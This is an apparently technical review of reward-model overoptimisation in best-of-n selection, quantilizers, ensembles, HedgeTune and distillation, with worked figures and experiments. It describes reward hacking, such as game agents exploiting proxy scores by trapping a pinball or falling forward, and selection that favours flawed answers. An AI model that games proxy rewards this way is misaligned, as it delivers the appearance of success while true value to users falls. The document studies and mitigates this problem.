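Suppose four of the models give a flawed response 4 and the fifth gives it 14, while all five give a good response 5. The flawed response has the higher average, 6 against 5, so one faulty model is enough to get it selected. Its minimum is 4, so ranking by the minimum selects the good response. The disagreement penalty, which the paper sets at half the variance, also selects the good response, because the flawed response's scores have a variance of 16, which lowers its combined score to −2.

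The gold model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the main results are for proxies with 44 million. At n = 12,500, all three methods of combining proxies improved on the typical single proxy, by up to about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gold score still fell at high n when the proxies were averaged, but not with the other two methods.

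This was better than an earlier guess by Leo Gao might have suggested. In a forum discussion of the 2022 results by Gao and colleagues, he guessed that ten small reward models trained in this simple way would do a lot worse than a single model ten times the size. The ensemble experiments don't quite settle that question, because they mostly compare five models with a single model the same size as each of them. But they show that ensembles still help when the individual proxies are larger.

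Running five models takes more compute than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate reward models with one shared network that produces three scores. The shared network uses less compute and led to similar gold scores, but in reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n.

No way of combining an ensemble's scores helps when every member overrates the same response, and models trained on the same data from the same starting network are likely to share some errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

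### What a gold model can miss

The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. In the riddle example, it gave the pothole answer a higher score than the usual solution, "A sponge". On that prompt, best-of-30,000 would count as an improvement over best-of-10 in the experiment.

Leo Gao listed three gaps between a reward model and human intentions. The model may be unreliable on responses unlike its training data, it may not fully capture that data, and the data may not reflect what people want, for example when labellers choose an answer that only looks good. A gold-model experiment includes the first two gaps but not the third, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say the third gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do.

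These experiments also can't detect errors that the gold and proxy models share. If both overrate long answers, harder selection returns longer answers and the gold score keeps rising, so the experiment shows no harm. Gao and colleagues built all their models on GPT-3 and mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real settings. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which removes one source of shared errors. But a proxy also learns the gold model's mistakes by training on its labels, and a proxy that reproduced those labels perfectly would appear to have no errors.

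Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show how much a result can depend on the gold model. They trained language models to write stories, using proxy judges that either gave a verdict immediately or reasoned in writing first. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with it more often than the immediate judges did. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold score.

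However, the gold model is an immediate judge from the same model family, so it may share the preferences of the judges it favoured. In one of the highly rated cases, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger model from the same family compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it chose the immediate judges' side in 42, too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

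## Experiments checked against independent ground truth

On a maths test with an answer key, harder selection helps only if it finds more right answers, regardless of how the reward model scores them. Games allow a similar check, because software can record exactly what an agent did. Such experiments expose errors that a gold model and a proxy share, but researchers can use them to study only goals simple enough for a program to check.

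### Quantilizers in three games

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard reinforcement-learning tasks. He gave the agents a flawed proxy score and used the true value only to evaluate them.

| Task | Proxy score | True value | Human demonstrations | Number in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each moment | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | 9 |
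| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Distance covered plus time before falling | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | 4 |

Reinforcement-learning agents that maximised each proxy learned to exploit it. The car waited on the right-hand hill to keep collecting points, since crossing the finish line would have ended the run. The hopper, a one-legged robot, leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and nudged the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely.

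Carey played Mountain Car himself, shared the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer and took the pinball games from a public collection of human play. (His breakdown of the Hopper demonstrations, 1,462 by him and 2,273 by the volunteer, adds up to 3,735, a hundred short of his total.)

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on that fraction to predict the demonstrator's next action, a technique called behavioural cloning. He trained the imitation agent the same way on all the demonstrations. His description of the method gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but his results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and his main positive result is at 0.01.

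The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the proxy maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q did about the same. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore true of the maximiser but not of imitation.

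Hopper went well because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop further. The demonstrations with the highest proxy scores were therefore better than average by the true measure too. A designer who can measure the true value of the demonstrations can check for this correlation before training anything.

Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, but the quantilizers' poor results there don't contradict the theorem. Lowering q should raise the proxy score, but Carey found no clear trend in this task, so the trained agents were probably not close to true quantilizers. At q = 0.01, the network had about four games to learn from, so the experiment is better evidence about cloning from a handful of games than about the selection rule.

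The guarantee may not hold even for a well-trained clone. The cost bound applies to an agent that draws one of the top demonstrations and reproduces it, but a clone makes a new decision at every step and can reach situations that no demonstrator met. In Hopper, the networks predicted whether each joint would push forwards, push backwards or do nothing, and the agent then made the average movement. If half the demonstrators pushed forwards and half pushed backwards, the agent would do nothing, even though no demonstrator had done that. The agent also always made the same movement in the same position, so it lacked the random choice that the worst-case argument requires.

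Carey also mentions that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch rediscovered the idea independently. In 2017 they used it for planning with a learned model of the world, with the model's predicted result for a plan as the proxy score. Carey says they did not analyse in much detail why it worked.

### Best-of-n with an answer key

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and their χ² rule on three sets of questions:

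- **GSM8K:** about 1,000 short word problems at primary-school level.
- **MMLU:** the college mathematics and college chemistry parts of a multiple-choice exam, with about 100 questions each.
- **MATH:** 512 harder problems, sampled at random from a larger test.

A response counted as correct if its final answer was correct. The base policies were five language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the proxies were four reward models with 1.4 to about 8 billion. For each question and base policy, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly drew smaller batches from this pool to simulate each value of n, up to 8,192.

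With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with n and then fell below the base policy's. With ArmoRM, the largest, accuracy was still well above the base policy's at n = 8,192. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base policy's accuracy, so +10% would mean a rise from 50% to 55%.

| Base policy | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, χ² rule | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, χ² rule |
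|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The same pattern holds across the full results, which cover 44 combinations of task, base policy and reward model. Best-of-8,192 did worse than a single draw in nine of them, and OASST was the reward model in all nine. On MATH, however, a reward model with 3 billion parameters gave greater gains than the larger ArmoRM for every base policy tested.

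The χ² rule had the higher average in 28 of the 44 combinations and best-of-8,192 in 15, with one tie. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the χ² rule, because the researchers used the best value of its caution setting β but fixed n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, the two rules performed about equally, as the theory predicts for questions with only right and wrong answers.

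The χ² rule is therefore most useful to someone who can't tune n and has a poor reward model. On GSM8K, it avoided best-of-n's losses with OASST but gave up part of the gain available from the best reward model, most visibly with Mistral 7B. With small values of β, accuracy still dipped a little at large n in some settings. The researchers attribute this to their fallback, which returned the best-of-n choice when the rule rejected every response in a batch.

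The figures for very large n depend on only a few responses. A batch of 8,192 is about two-fifths the size of the pool, so the same few top-scoring responses are selected repeatedly. A fresh pool could have different top-scoring responses, which could completely change the result for any single question.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small trial on 128 open-ended requests. The results were too noisy to tell the two rules apart. The trial also lacked independent ground truth, because another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged which answers were better.

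### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

The χ² rule is cautious about high density ratios, whatever a response looks like. Block tried a more targeted approach with Zhuohao Yu and Steven Wu in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They keep ordinary best-of-n but lower the score of any response that looks unlike the base policy's usual output. They call the penalty "caution" and compute it in four steps:

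1. Draw ordinary responses from the base policy and feed them to the reward model. Record the numbers that its first ten layers produce, which are its internal description of each response.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict those numbers from the text.
3. For a new response, measure how far the prediction is from the reward model's actual numbers. The error tends to be small for familiar kinds of text and large for unusual ones.
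4. Subtract a multiple of the squared error from the proxy score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that encourages an agent to explore by giving it a bonus for reaching states where its predictions are bad. Training the second network requires prompts and sampled responses, but no human labels. Scoring a response takes about as much compute as running the reward model again.

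The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the base policy. The main proxy was another OASST reward model, built on a different network from the one Huang and colleagues used. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K's training problems, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, tested it on unfamiliar questions. n ranged from 1 to 512. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent.

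| Benchmark | Reward model: peak | Reward model: n = 512 | With penalty: peak | With penalty: n = 512 | Penalty alone: peak | Penalty alone: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty raised peak accuracy in all three cases and made the later fall smaller. At n = 512 on GSM8K, it added 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative. The 15.5% figure compares the best penalized result at any n to the unpenalized result at n = 512. The paper's table shows accuracy falling 1.5 points from its peak on GSM8K and by more elsewhere, although the text describes accuracy as rising steadily with n.

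**Strength of the penalty.** The researchers put the proxy score and the penalty on the same scale and varied the penalty's weight, λ. In another set of GSM8K runs, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results. The paper's formula subtracts λ times the penalty from the full score, but the researchers label λ = 1 as the penalty alone in their results, which implies a weighted average of the two.

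**Choice of network.** Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the prediction error of the simplified ones but led to slightly lower accuracy at n = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers attribute this to a very capable predictor also predicting the features of unusual responses well, so that its error no longer distinguishes them. Predicting the outputs of a random network, a common version of curiosity, worked much less well and never raised peak accuracy above that of the reward model alone.

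On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results. The researchers argue that the reward model is unreliable on problems much harder than those in its training data, while the penalty still favours familiar patterns. Another possible reason is that a preference for familiar responses filters out those with the wrong format. The researchers instructed the model to end with four hash signs and the final number, and they acknowledge in the appendix that many responses to the easier problems contained the right answer but didn't strictly follow this format.

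The case studies show the same pattern. One response to a problem about laundry had the highest proxy score out of 1,000, although it was wrong and broke the format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct, properly formatted response about hamsters and guinea pigs rose from 976th to first. The 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard is hard to explain by bad reasoning alone, because many of the benchmark's questions offer only a few options, and random guessing would do better. Selection therefore probably did some of its measured harm by favoring badly formatted responses, and the penalty probably helped in part by restoring the format. Formatting matters when a program has to read the answer, but fixing it is much easier than detecting wrong reasoning.

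The researchers also compared their penalty with the χ² rule, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson on GSM8K. The penalty was the most stable of the four as n grew, and combining it with any of the other three did not make it more stable.

They prove an advantage over best-of-n in a simplified model, where responses are normally distributed points in a high-dimensional space. The reward model scores the relevant dimensions correctly, but its score also depends on irrelevant ones. If both sets of dimensions contribute equally and independently to the proxy score, best-of-n obtains about 71% of the true value that a perfect scorer would get from the same draws, as in the earlier example of normal error. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant dimensions, the share approaches 100% as n grows. True value never falls under best-of-n in this model, so the theorem shows that the penalty can increase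 the true value obtained at large n, but not that it prevents the collapse seen in the experiments.

A penalty for unfamiliarity also can't catch a mistake written in the base policy's usual style. Adding the penalty only changes the score used in best-of-n, so such a mistake can still become up to n times as likely as under the base policy.

### Checks that only pass or fail

On some tasks, a program or model called a verifier can judge whether an answer is right, for example by running tests on code. GSM8K comes from a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues on training verifiers for maths problems. A 2024 paper by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan covers the limits of resampling with imperfect verifiers. Huang and colleagues list it among the papers that observed overoptimisation with best-of-n.

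Resampling with a pass-or-fail verifier works differently from ranking, since the system can stop at the first answer that passes. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that the verifier passes a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts produce more accepted answers but don't make them more reliable. If the verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, accepted answers are right 95% of the time for a model with p = 0.5, but only 51% of the time for a model with p = 0.05.

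A real test mixes problems of different difficulty, and this can produce a peak. Suppose that the model solves half the problems with p = 0.5 and can't solve the others at all. With the same verifier, the results depend on the maximum number of attempts:

| Maximum attempts | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 3.8% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 45.2% | 11.5% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 22.4% | 30.0% |
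| 100 | 47.6% | 52.1% | 0.3% |

The system has solved nearly everything it can solve by the tenth attempt, and almost all the answers it accepts after that are wrong. Accuracy never falls, because the benchmark counts only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, the total score is highest with a limit of four attempts and negative with a limit of 100.

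### Why accuracy peaks at different values of n

With OASST reward models, accuracy on GSM8K peaked before n = 512 in one set of experiments and had dropped below the base policy's by n = 8,192 in the other. With better reward models, some of Huang and colleagues' curves were still rising at the largest n. Results on single questions help explain the difference.

As n grows, best-of-n returns the top-scoring response to a question nearly every time, so accuracy on that question approaches 100% if that response is right and zero if it is wrong. Accuracy on a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions whose top-scoring response is right. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong responses to one GSM8K problem. With ArmoRM, the top-scoring response was right, so a large n was safe for that problem.

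The speed of the fall depends on how rare the misleading responses are. Suppose the reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one on 80% of questions, and the base policy is right 30% of the time on those questions. On the other 20%, the base policy is right 60% of the time, but a rare wrong answer gets the highest score.

| Frequency of the misleading answer | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 8,192 |
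|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 96.8% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 88.8% |

Making the misleading answer a hundred times rarer barely doubles the best n, but it delays most of the decline until n is in the thousands. An experiment that stopped at n = 512 would show a large drop with the more common misleading answer and hardly any with the rarer one. A reported peak therefore applies only to the combination of questions, base policy and reward model that produced it.

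Question difficulty also matters. If a reward model scores more of the hard questions wrongly, accuracy on them approaches a lower limit as the number of draws grows. This may be why selection with the same reward model lost more of its peak accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K. A base policy that is already right most of the time also has little to gain from more draws, so the harm can outweigh the benefit after fewer of them.

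### What accuracy leaves out

An answer key checks only the final answer. A response can reach the right number through invalid steps, and if a reward model gives high scores to confident but faulty reasoning, selection could make such responses more common without lowering accuracy. Huang and colleagues expect that grading whole proofs might give different results. Well-reasoned proofs might be much rarer than right answers, which would make coverage worse and could give the χ² rule a real advantage over best-of-n.

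Like win rate, accuracy gives every failure the same score. A wrong sum and a seriously harmful response both score zero, so a maths benchmark can't test for the rare disasters that Taylor wanted to limit.

Such disasters might not appear in the test. If one response in a million were disastrous and had a very high proxy score, best-of-512 would return such a response on about 0.05% of questions, so a test with 1,000 questions would have a 60% chance of including none.

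Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per question, enough to contain events this rare, with about 20 million responses to GSM8K for each base policy. But the grading program checked only final answers, so it would have marked a disastrous response as just another wrong answer. Carey's pinball experiment did measure a specific bad behaviour, using code that detected when the ball was between the bumpers. He could write that code because players had already discovered the trick.

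## How selectivity is chosen in practice

With an answer key, it is easy to see where harder selection stops helping. A designer tuning a chatbot or a summariser usually has to pay for judgements of true value instead, so the practical problem is to find a good n or q with a limited number of them.

### Estimating the whole curve from one batch

The designer takes prompts that were not used to train the reward model, samples N candidates for each, and gets a proxy score and a true-value label for every candidate. The labels can come from people, an automatic test, or a judge that is more accurate than the proxy but too slow for everyday use.

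As in the gold-model experiments, one batch is enough to test every n up to N. The general estimator averages over every group of n candidates in the batch. *WebGPT* derives it in an appendix, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains it.

Sort the batch from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The candidate at rank i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(i−1, n−1) such groups out of C(N, n), so the candidate's weight is

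C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

The weighted average of the true-value labels is an unbiased estimate for best-of-n on that prompt. Here are the weights for a batch of four, with invented labels:

| Rank by proxy score | True value | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
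| **Estimated true value** | | **5.0** | **5.8** | **5.3** | **4.0** |

Four labels are enough for a whole curve, which here peaks at n = 2. Running best-of-n once for each n from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 candidates per prompt, but a single batch of 64 covers every n. The same batch can be used to estimate a quantilizer's true value, which is roughly the average label in the top fraction q of the batch (6.5 for q = 1/2 in the table).

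The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. The top candidate's weight is n/N, so at n = N the estimate for a prompt depends on one label. It helps to use a batch several times larger than the largest n being considered and to average over many prompts. If labels are expensive, the designer can skip labeling candidates with almost no weight. With N = 1,000 and n = 100, for example, the top 50 candidates have more than 99% of the weight.

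The winner's curse also applies to choosing the highest point on a noisy curve, because that point is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. The designer should therefore measure the chosen setting again on fresh prompts.

*WebGPT* used this estimator without a human label for every answer. The researchers trained a second reward model on a separate part of the comparison data, selected answers with the first model and scored them with the second. These scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected the scores to become too high at some larger n, because selection would find answers that both models overrate.

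### HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a more formal method, HedgeTune, which looks for the setting where the slope of the true-value curve is zero. For best-of-n, differentiating the earlier formula for expected true value, with v(u) as the average true value at proxy quantile u, gives the equation that HedgeTune solves:

∫ v(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

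The middle factor is positive for quantiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below. Raising n slightly moves probability from the lower group to the upper one, and at the solution the true value gained equals the true value lost. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of proxy scores and true values for a set of responses.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile.
3. Replace the integral with a sum over the pairs, and find the n that makes it zero by a standard numerical method such as bisection.
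4. Round to a whole number.

In the paper's toy example, v(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. True value rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The equation's solution is √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good. The expected true value is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at n = 80.

HedgeTune doesn't need the language model's probabilities, but it does need pairs of scores and true values. For best-of-n, the batch estimator already produces the whole curve from the same kind of data, and looking at the whole curve is safer. HedgeTune looks for a point where the slope is zero and relies on a theorem that the curve turns at most once. That theorem fails in general, so the point may be a minimum. Suppose that a response is good (1) if its score is between the 30th and 50th percentiles or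 between the 95th and 99th, and bad (0) otherwise. The true value under best-of-n is then 0.24 at n = 1, 0.20 at n = 4, 0.54 at n = 40 and 0.36 at n = 100. A numerical search that starts near n = 4 could settle on almost the worst setting in that range.

For soft best-of-n, the designer fixes n and tunes the temperature. Within each batch, the rule gives every candidate some probability of selection, and HedgeTune calculates the covariance between true value and proxy quantile under those probabilities. The best temperature makes the average of this covariance across batches zero. The paper's main text gives a simpler condition that pools all the selected responses, but only the within-batch condition follows from the derivation in the appendix. According to the appendix, the search is much harder for soft best-of-n than for the other rules, because simple estimates make the calculation numerically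 unstable.

### Best-of-Poisson

The third rule HedgeTune tunes is best-of-Poisson, which sets n for each request to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The average number of candidates is μ + 1. The designer can adjust selectivity continuously because μ can be any positive number, whereas n in best-of-n must be a whole number.

The winner's quantile is at most u if the guaranteed draw and all the extra draws are at most u, which has probability u × e^(−μ(1−u)). The density ratio is the slope of that expression,

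(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

Its maximum is μ + 1, at u = 1. Best-of-Poisson therefore has the same worst-case cost bound as best-of-n with the same average number of candidates.

Best-of-Poisson sampling is meant to approximate the tilted policy without computing it directly. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same average score.

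When scores are evenly spread, ordinary best-of-n is already very close to the tilted policy. At an average quantile of 94.1%, the tilted policy and best-of-Poisson both have a KL divergence of about 1.833 nats, and best-of-16 has 1.835. Best-of-Poisson also needs 16.9 candidates on average to reach that quantile, rather than 16. A designer can always make the spread even by converting scores to quantiles, but best-of-Poisson then approximates a policy tilted by rank, which is the best policy for win rate rather than for average score. The more useful advantage of best-of-Poisson is that it can be adjusted continuously, which helps mainly when the best n is very small.

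### What the tuning experiments found

The first experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used a deliberately broken proxy. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true values. The proxy copied those scores but reversed the order of the best summaries, with the reversed share ranging from 5% to 20% of the total. The researchers measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

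True value rose and then fell for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its tuned temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. That comparison holds n fixed, so it shows the benefit of tuning over not tuning at all. A designer who can lower n could avoid much of the same loss while generating fewer candidates.

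The second experiment used 44-million-parameter reward models as proxies, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. The labels had either no noise or 25% noise, and each combination was run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning n, μ or the temperature kept it at the peak. For a proxy that disagrees with the gold model throughout, the best setting is no selection.

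This experiment used about 10 million scored responses, so it gives little idea of how few labels would be enough. The conference slides for *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describe HedgeTune as a one-time calibration that needs only "a small set" of pairs. They also report that tuning reduced reward hacking in further tests on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions with checkable answers, even with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

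*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small set of checked answers to tune several numbers instead of one. It combines language models and reward models in a weighted sum of logarithms, with each model's weight set according to its reliability. It reports that the calibrated combination improved steadily with more samples and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models. Correlated errors between the models matter a great deal, as they do for ensembles of reward models.

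### Whether a tuned setting transfers

**One setting for all prompts.** A single n is a compromise if the proxy is more reliable on some prompts than on others. Suppose the top-scoring flaw from the earlier probability model, which has a true value of −1, affects 1 candidate in 100 on half the prompts and 1 in 100,000 on the rest.

| Setting | Less reliable prompts | More reliable prompts | Average true value |
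|---|---|---|---|
| n = 9 for every prompt | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| n = 6 and n = 223 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Using a separate setting for each kind of prompt gives better results, and nearly all of the gain is on the prompts where the proxy is reliable. But the system then draws about 115 candidates per prompt on average instead of 9, and it has to classify each prompt.

Tuning n for each prompt makes little sense, because anyone with true-value labels for a prompt's candidates could return the best one. A designer can instead tune n for groups of prompts, such as programming and casual chat, although each group has fewer labels than the full set. The other option is a rule like *Best-of-Tails*, which adapts to the scores, but the scores don't show whether the proxy is right.

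A fixed n carries over between prompts better than a fixed score threshold or temperature. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts, which is why the first HedgeTune experiment used a single Reddit post. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking of the candidates, so differences in score scale between prompts don't affect it. A fixed score threshold may accept half the candidates for one prompt and one in a thousand for another. The selectivity of a fixed temperature can also vary between prompts unless the designer converts scores to quantiles first.

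**A new base policy.** An updated language model may produce the flaw more or less often. Suppose a designer tuned n to 22 when the flaw affected 1 candidate in 1,000. If the new model produces the flaw ten times as often, best-of-22 has a true value of 0.57, compared with 0.75 at the new best setting, n = 6. If it produces the flaw a tenth as often, best-of-22 has a true value of 0.95, compared with 0.97 at n = 70. In this example, an n that has become too high loses far more true value than one that has become too low, so it makes sense to reduce n after an update until new measurements are available.

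There are few experiments on this. The two base policies that Gao and colleagues compared had nearly the same best KL divergence, but they are only one pair of related models. In reinforcement learning, *WebGPT* used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL budgets for its largest model, then used the results to guide the budgets for two smaller models. It stopped at about 12 nats for the 175-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 10.5 for the 760-million-parameter model. Because human evaluations were noisy and expensive, it put less effort into tuning the smaller models, so these figures may not be the best ones.

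**A new reward model** is a stronger reason to choose n again. In the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, the constants that determine the best n change with the size of the reward model. A KL limit doesn't carry over between methods either, so the best n can't be inferred from the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached with reinforcement learning before true value began to fall.

### Distilling best-of-n into a model

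Drawing 16 candidates for every request takes a lot of computation, so developers have tried to train models to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-16 would select, an approach called distillation. In 2024, Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed BOND (best-of-n distillation), which trains the model to match the whole distribution of best-of-n answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists BOND with related methods such as *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* and *Faster WIND*, which speeds up distillation done in repeated rounds.

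Distillation fixes the selectivity in advance. An operator who notices a problem has to go back to an earlier model or train again, whereas with ordinary best-of-n they could lower n immediately.

Selectivity multiplies when an operator selects again from a model trained on selected outputs. Under best-of-m, the winner's quantile is at most u with probability u^m. If a model reproduces that distribution exactly and the operator then applies best-of-n with the same proxy, the probability becomes (u^m)^n = u^(mn), which is best-of-mn. Distilling best-of-16 and then applying best-of-16 is thus equivalent to best-of-256. A flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 of the original model's candidates and always gets the top score would appear in 1.6% of the distilled model's answers, and in 22.6% after the second selection. Ten rounds of distilling best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024.

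These figures assume perfect imitation. A trained model only approximates its target, so it may give some answers more than n times their original probability, including answers the base policy would never have produced. The worst-case cost bound for best-of-n therefore doesn't automatically apply to a model distilled from it.

### What developers have disclosed

Some companies have described selection of both kinds. Google's technical report on its Gemma 3 models (2025) says that their reinforcement-learning stage built on improved versions of BOND and two other methods.

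When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it described selecting among sampled answers at the time of the request. On GPQA, it used compute equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model, and reached 84.8%. The product released that month did not include this method. On a benchmark of real software problems, Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score from 63.7% to 70.3% on the 489 problems it could run.

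These results show that a developer found heavy selection worthwhile on tasks with checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about how to set n, because we can't tell from a score at one value of n whether a smaller n would have done as well or a larger one better. They also provide little evidence about open-ended requests, where no test can discard bad candidates first.

### Failures too rare to appear in tuning

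A rare flaw may not appear in the tuning set. If it affects 1 candidate in 10,000, a set of 3,000 labelled candidates has a 74% chance of containing no examples of it.

An audit of the base policy can set a ceiling on selectivity. Suppose someone checks 3,000 base samples for a particular kind of serious failure and finds none. If the true frequency is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the frequency is about 0.1%. A 0.1-quantilizer or best-of-10 can raise the failure rate at most tenfold, so its failure rate is at most about 1%. If the audit finds one failure, the bounds rise to about 0.16% and 1.6%.

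The guarantee weakens as selection gets harder. After the same clean audit, the upper bound on the failure rate for best-of-64 is about 6%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the designer would need about 30,000 clean samples for best-of-10 and about 190,000 for best-of-64.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The samples are independent.** Suppose that the audit covers 30 responses to each of only 100 prompts, and that failures occur on certain prompts, where they make up a tenth of the responses. The audit would nearly always notice an affected prompt, but 100 prompts can only show that affected ones are rarer than about 3%. On those prompts a 0.1-quantilizer might fail every time, so the bound is about 3% instead of 1%. Checking one response to each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts avoids this.
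- **The base policy doesn't change.** The prompts must also come from the same distribution as in use, which fails if users search for prompts that cause trouble. Distillation counts as a change. If the audit took place before the developer distilled best-of-16 into the model, a 0.1-quantilizer on the new model could have a failure rate of up to 16%, even with perfect imitation.
- **The audit is reliable.** If the auditors recognise only half of all failures, every bound doubles. If they never recognise a certain kind, the audit provides no bound on it, however many samples they check.

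The designer could instead audit the selected outputs. If 3,000 answers chosen by the 0.1-quantilizer contain no failures, the 95% bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, a tenth of the bound from the same number of checks on the base policy. But this result applies only to the proxy and setting used in the audit, so a new reward model or a larger n requires another audit. An audit of the base policy is valid for any proxy score, including one from a future reward model, as long as the selection rule stays within the same density ratio.
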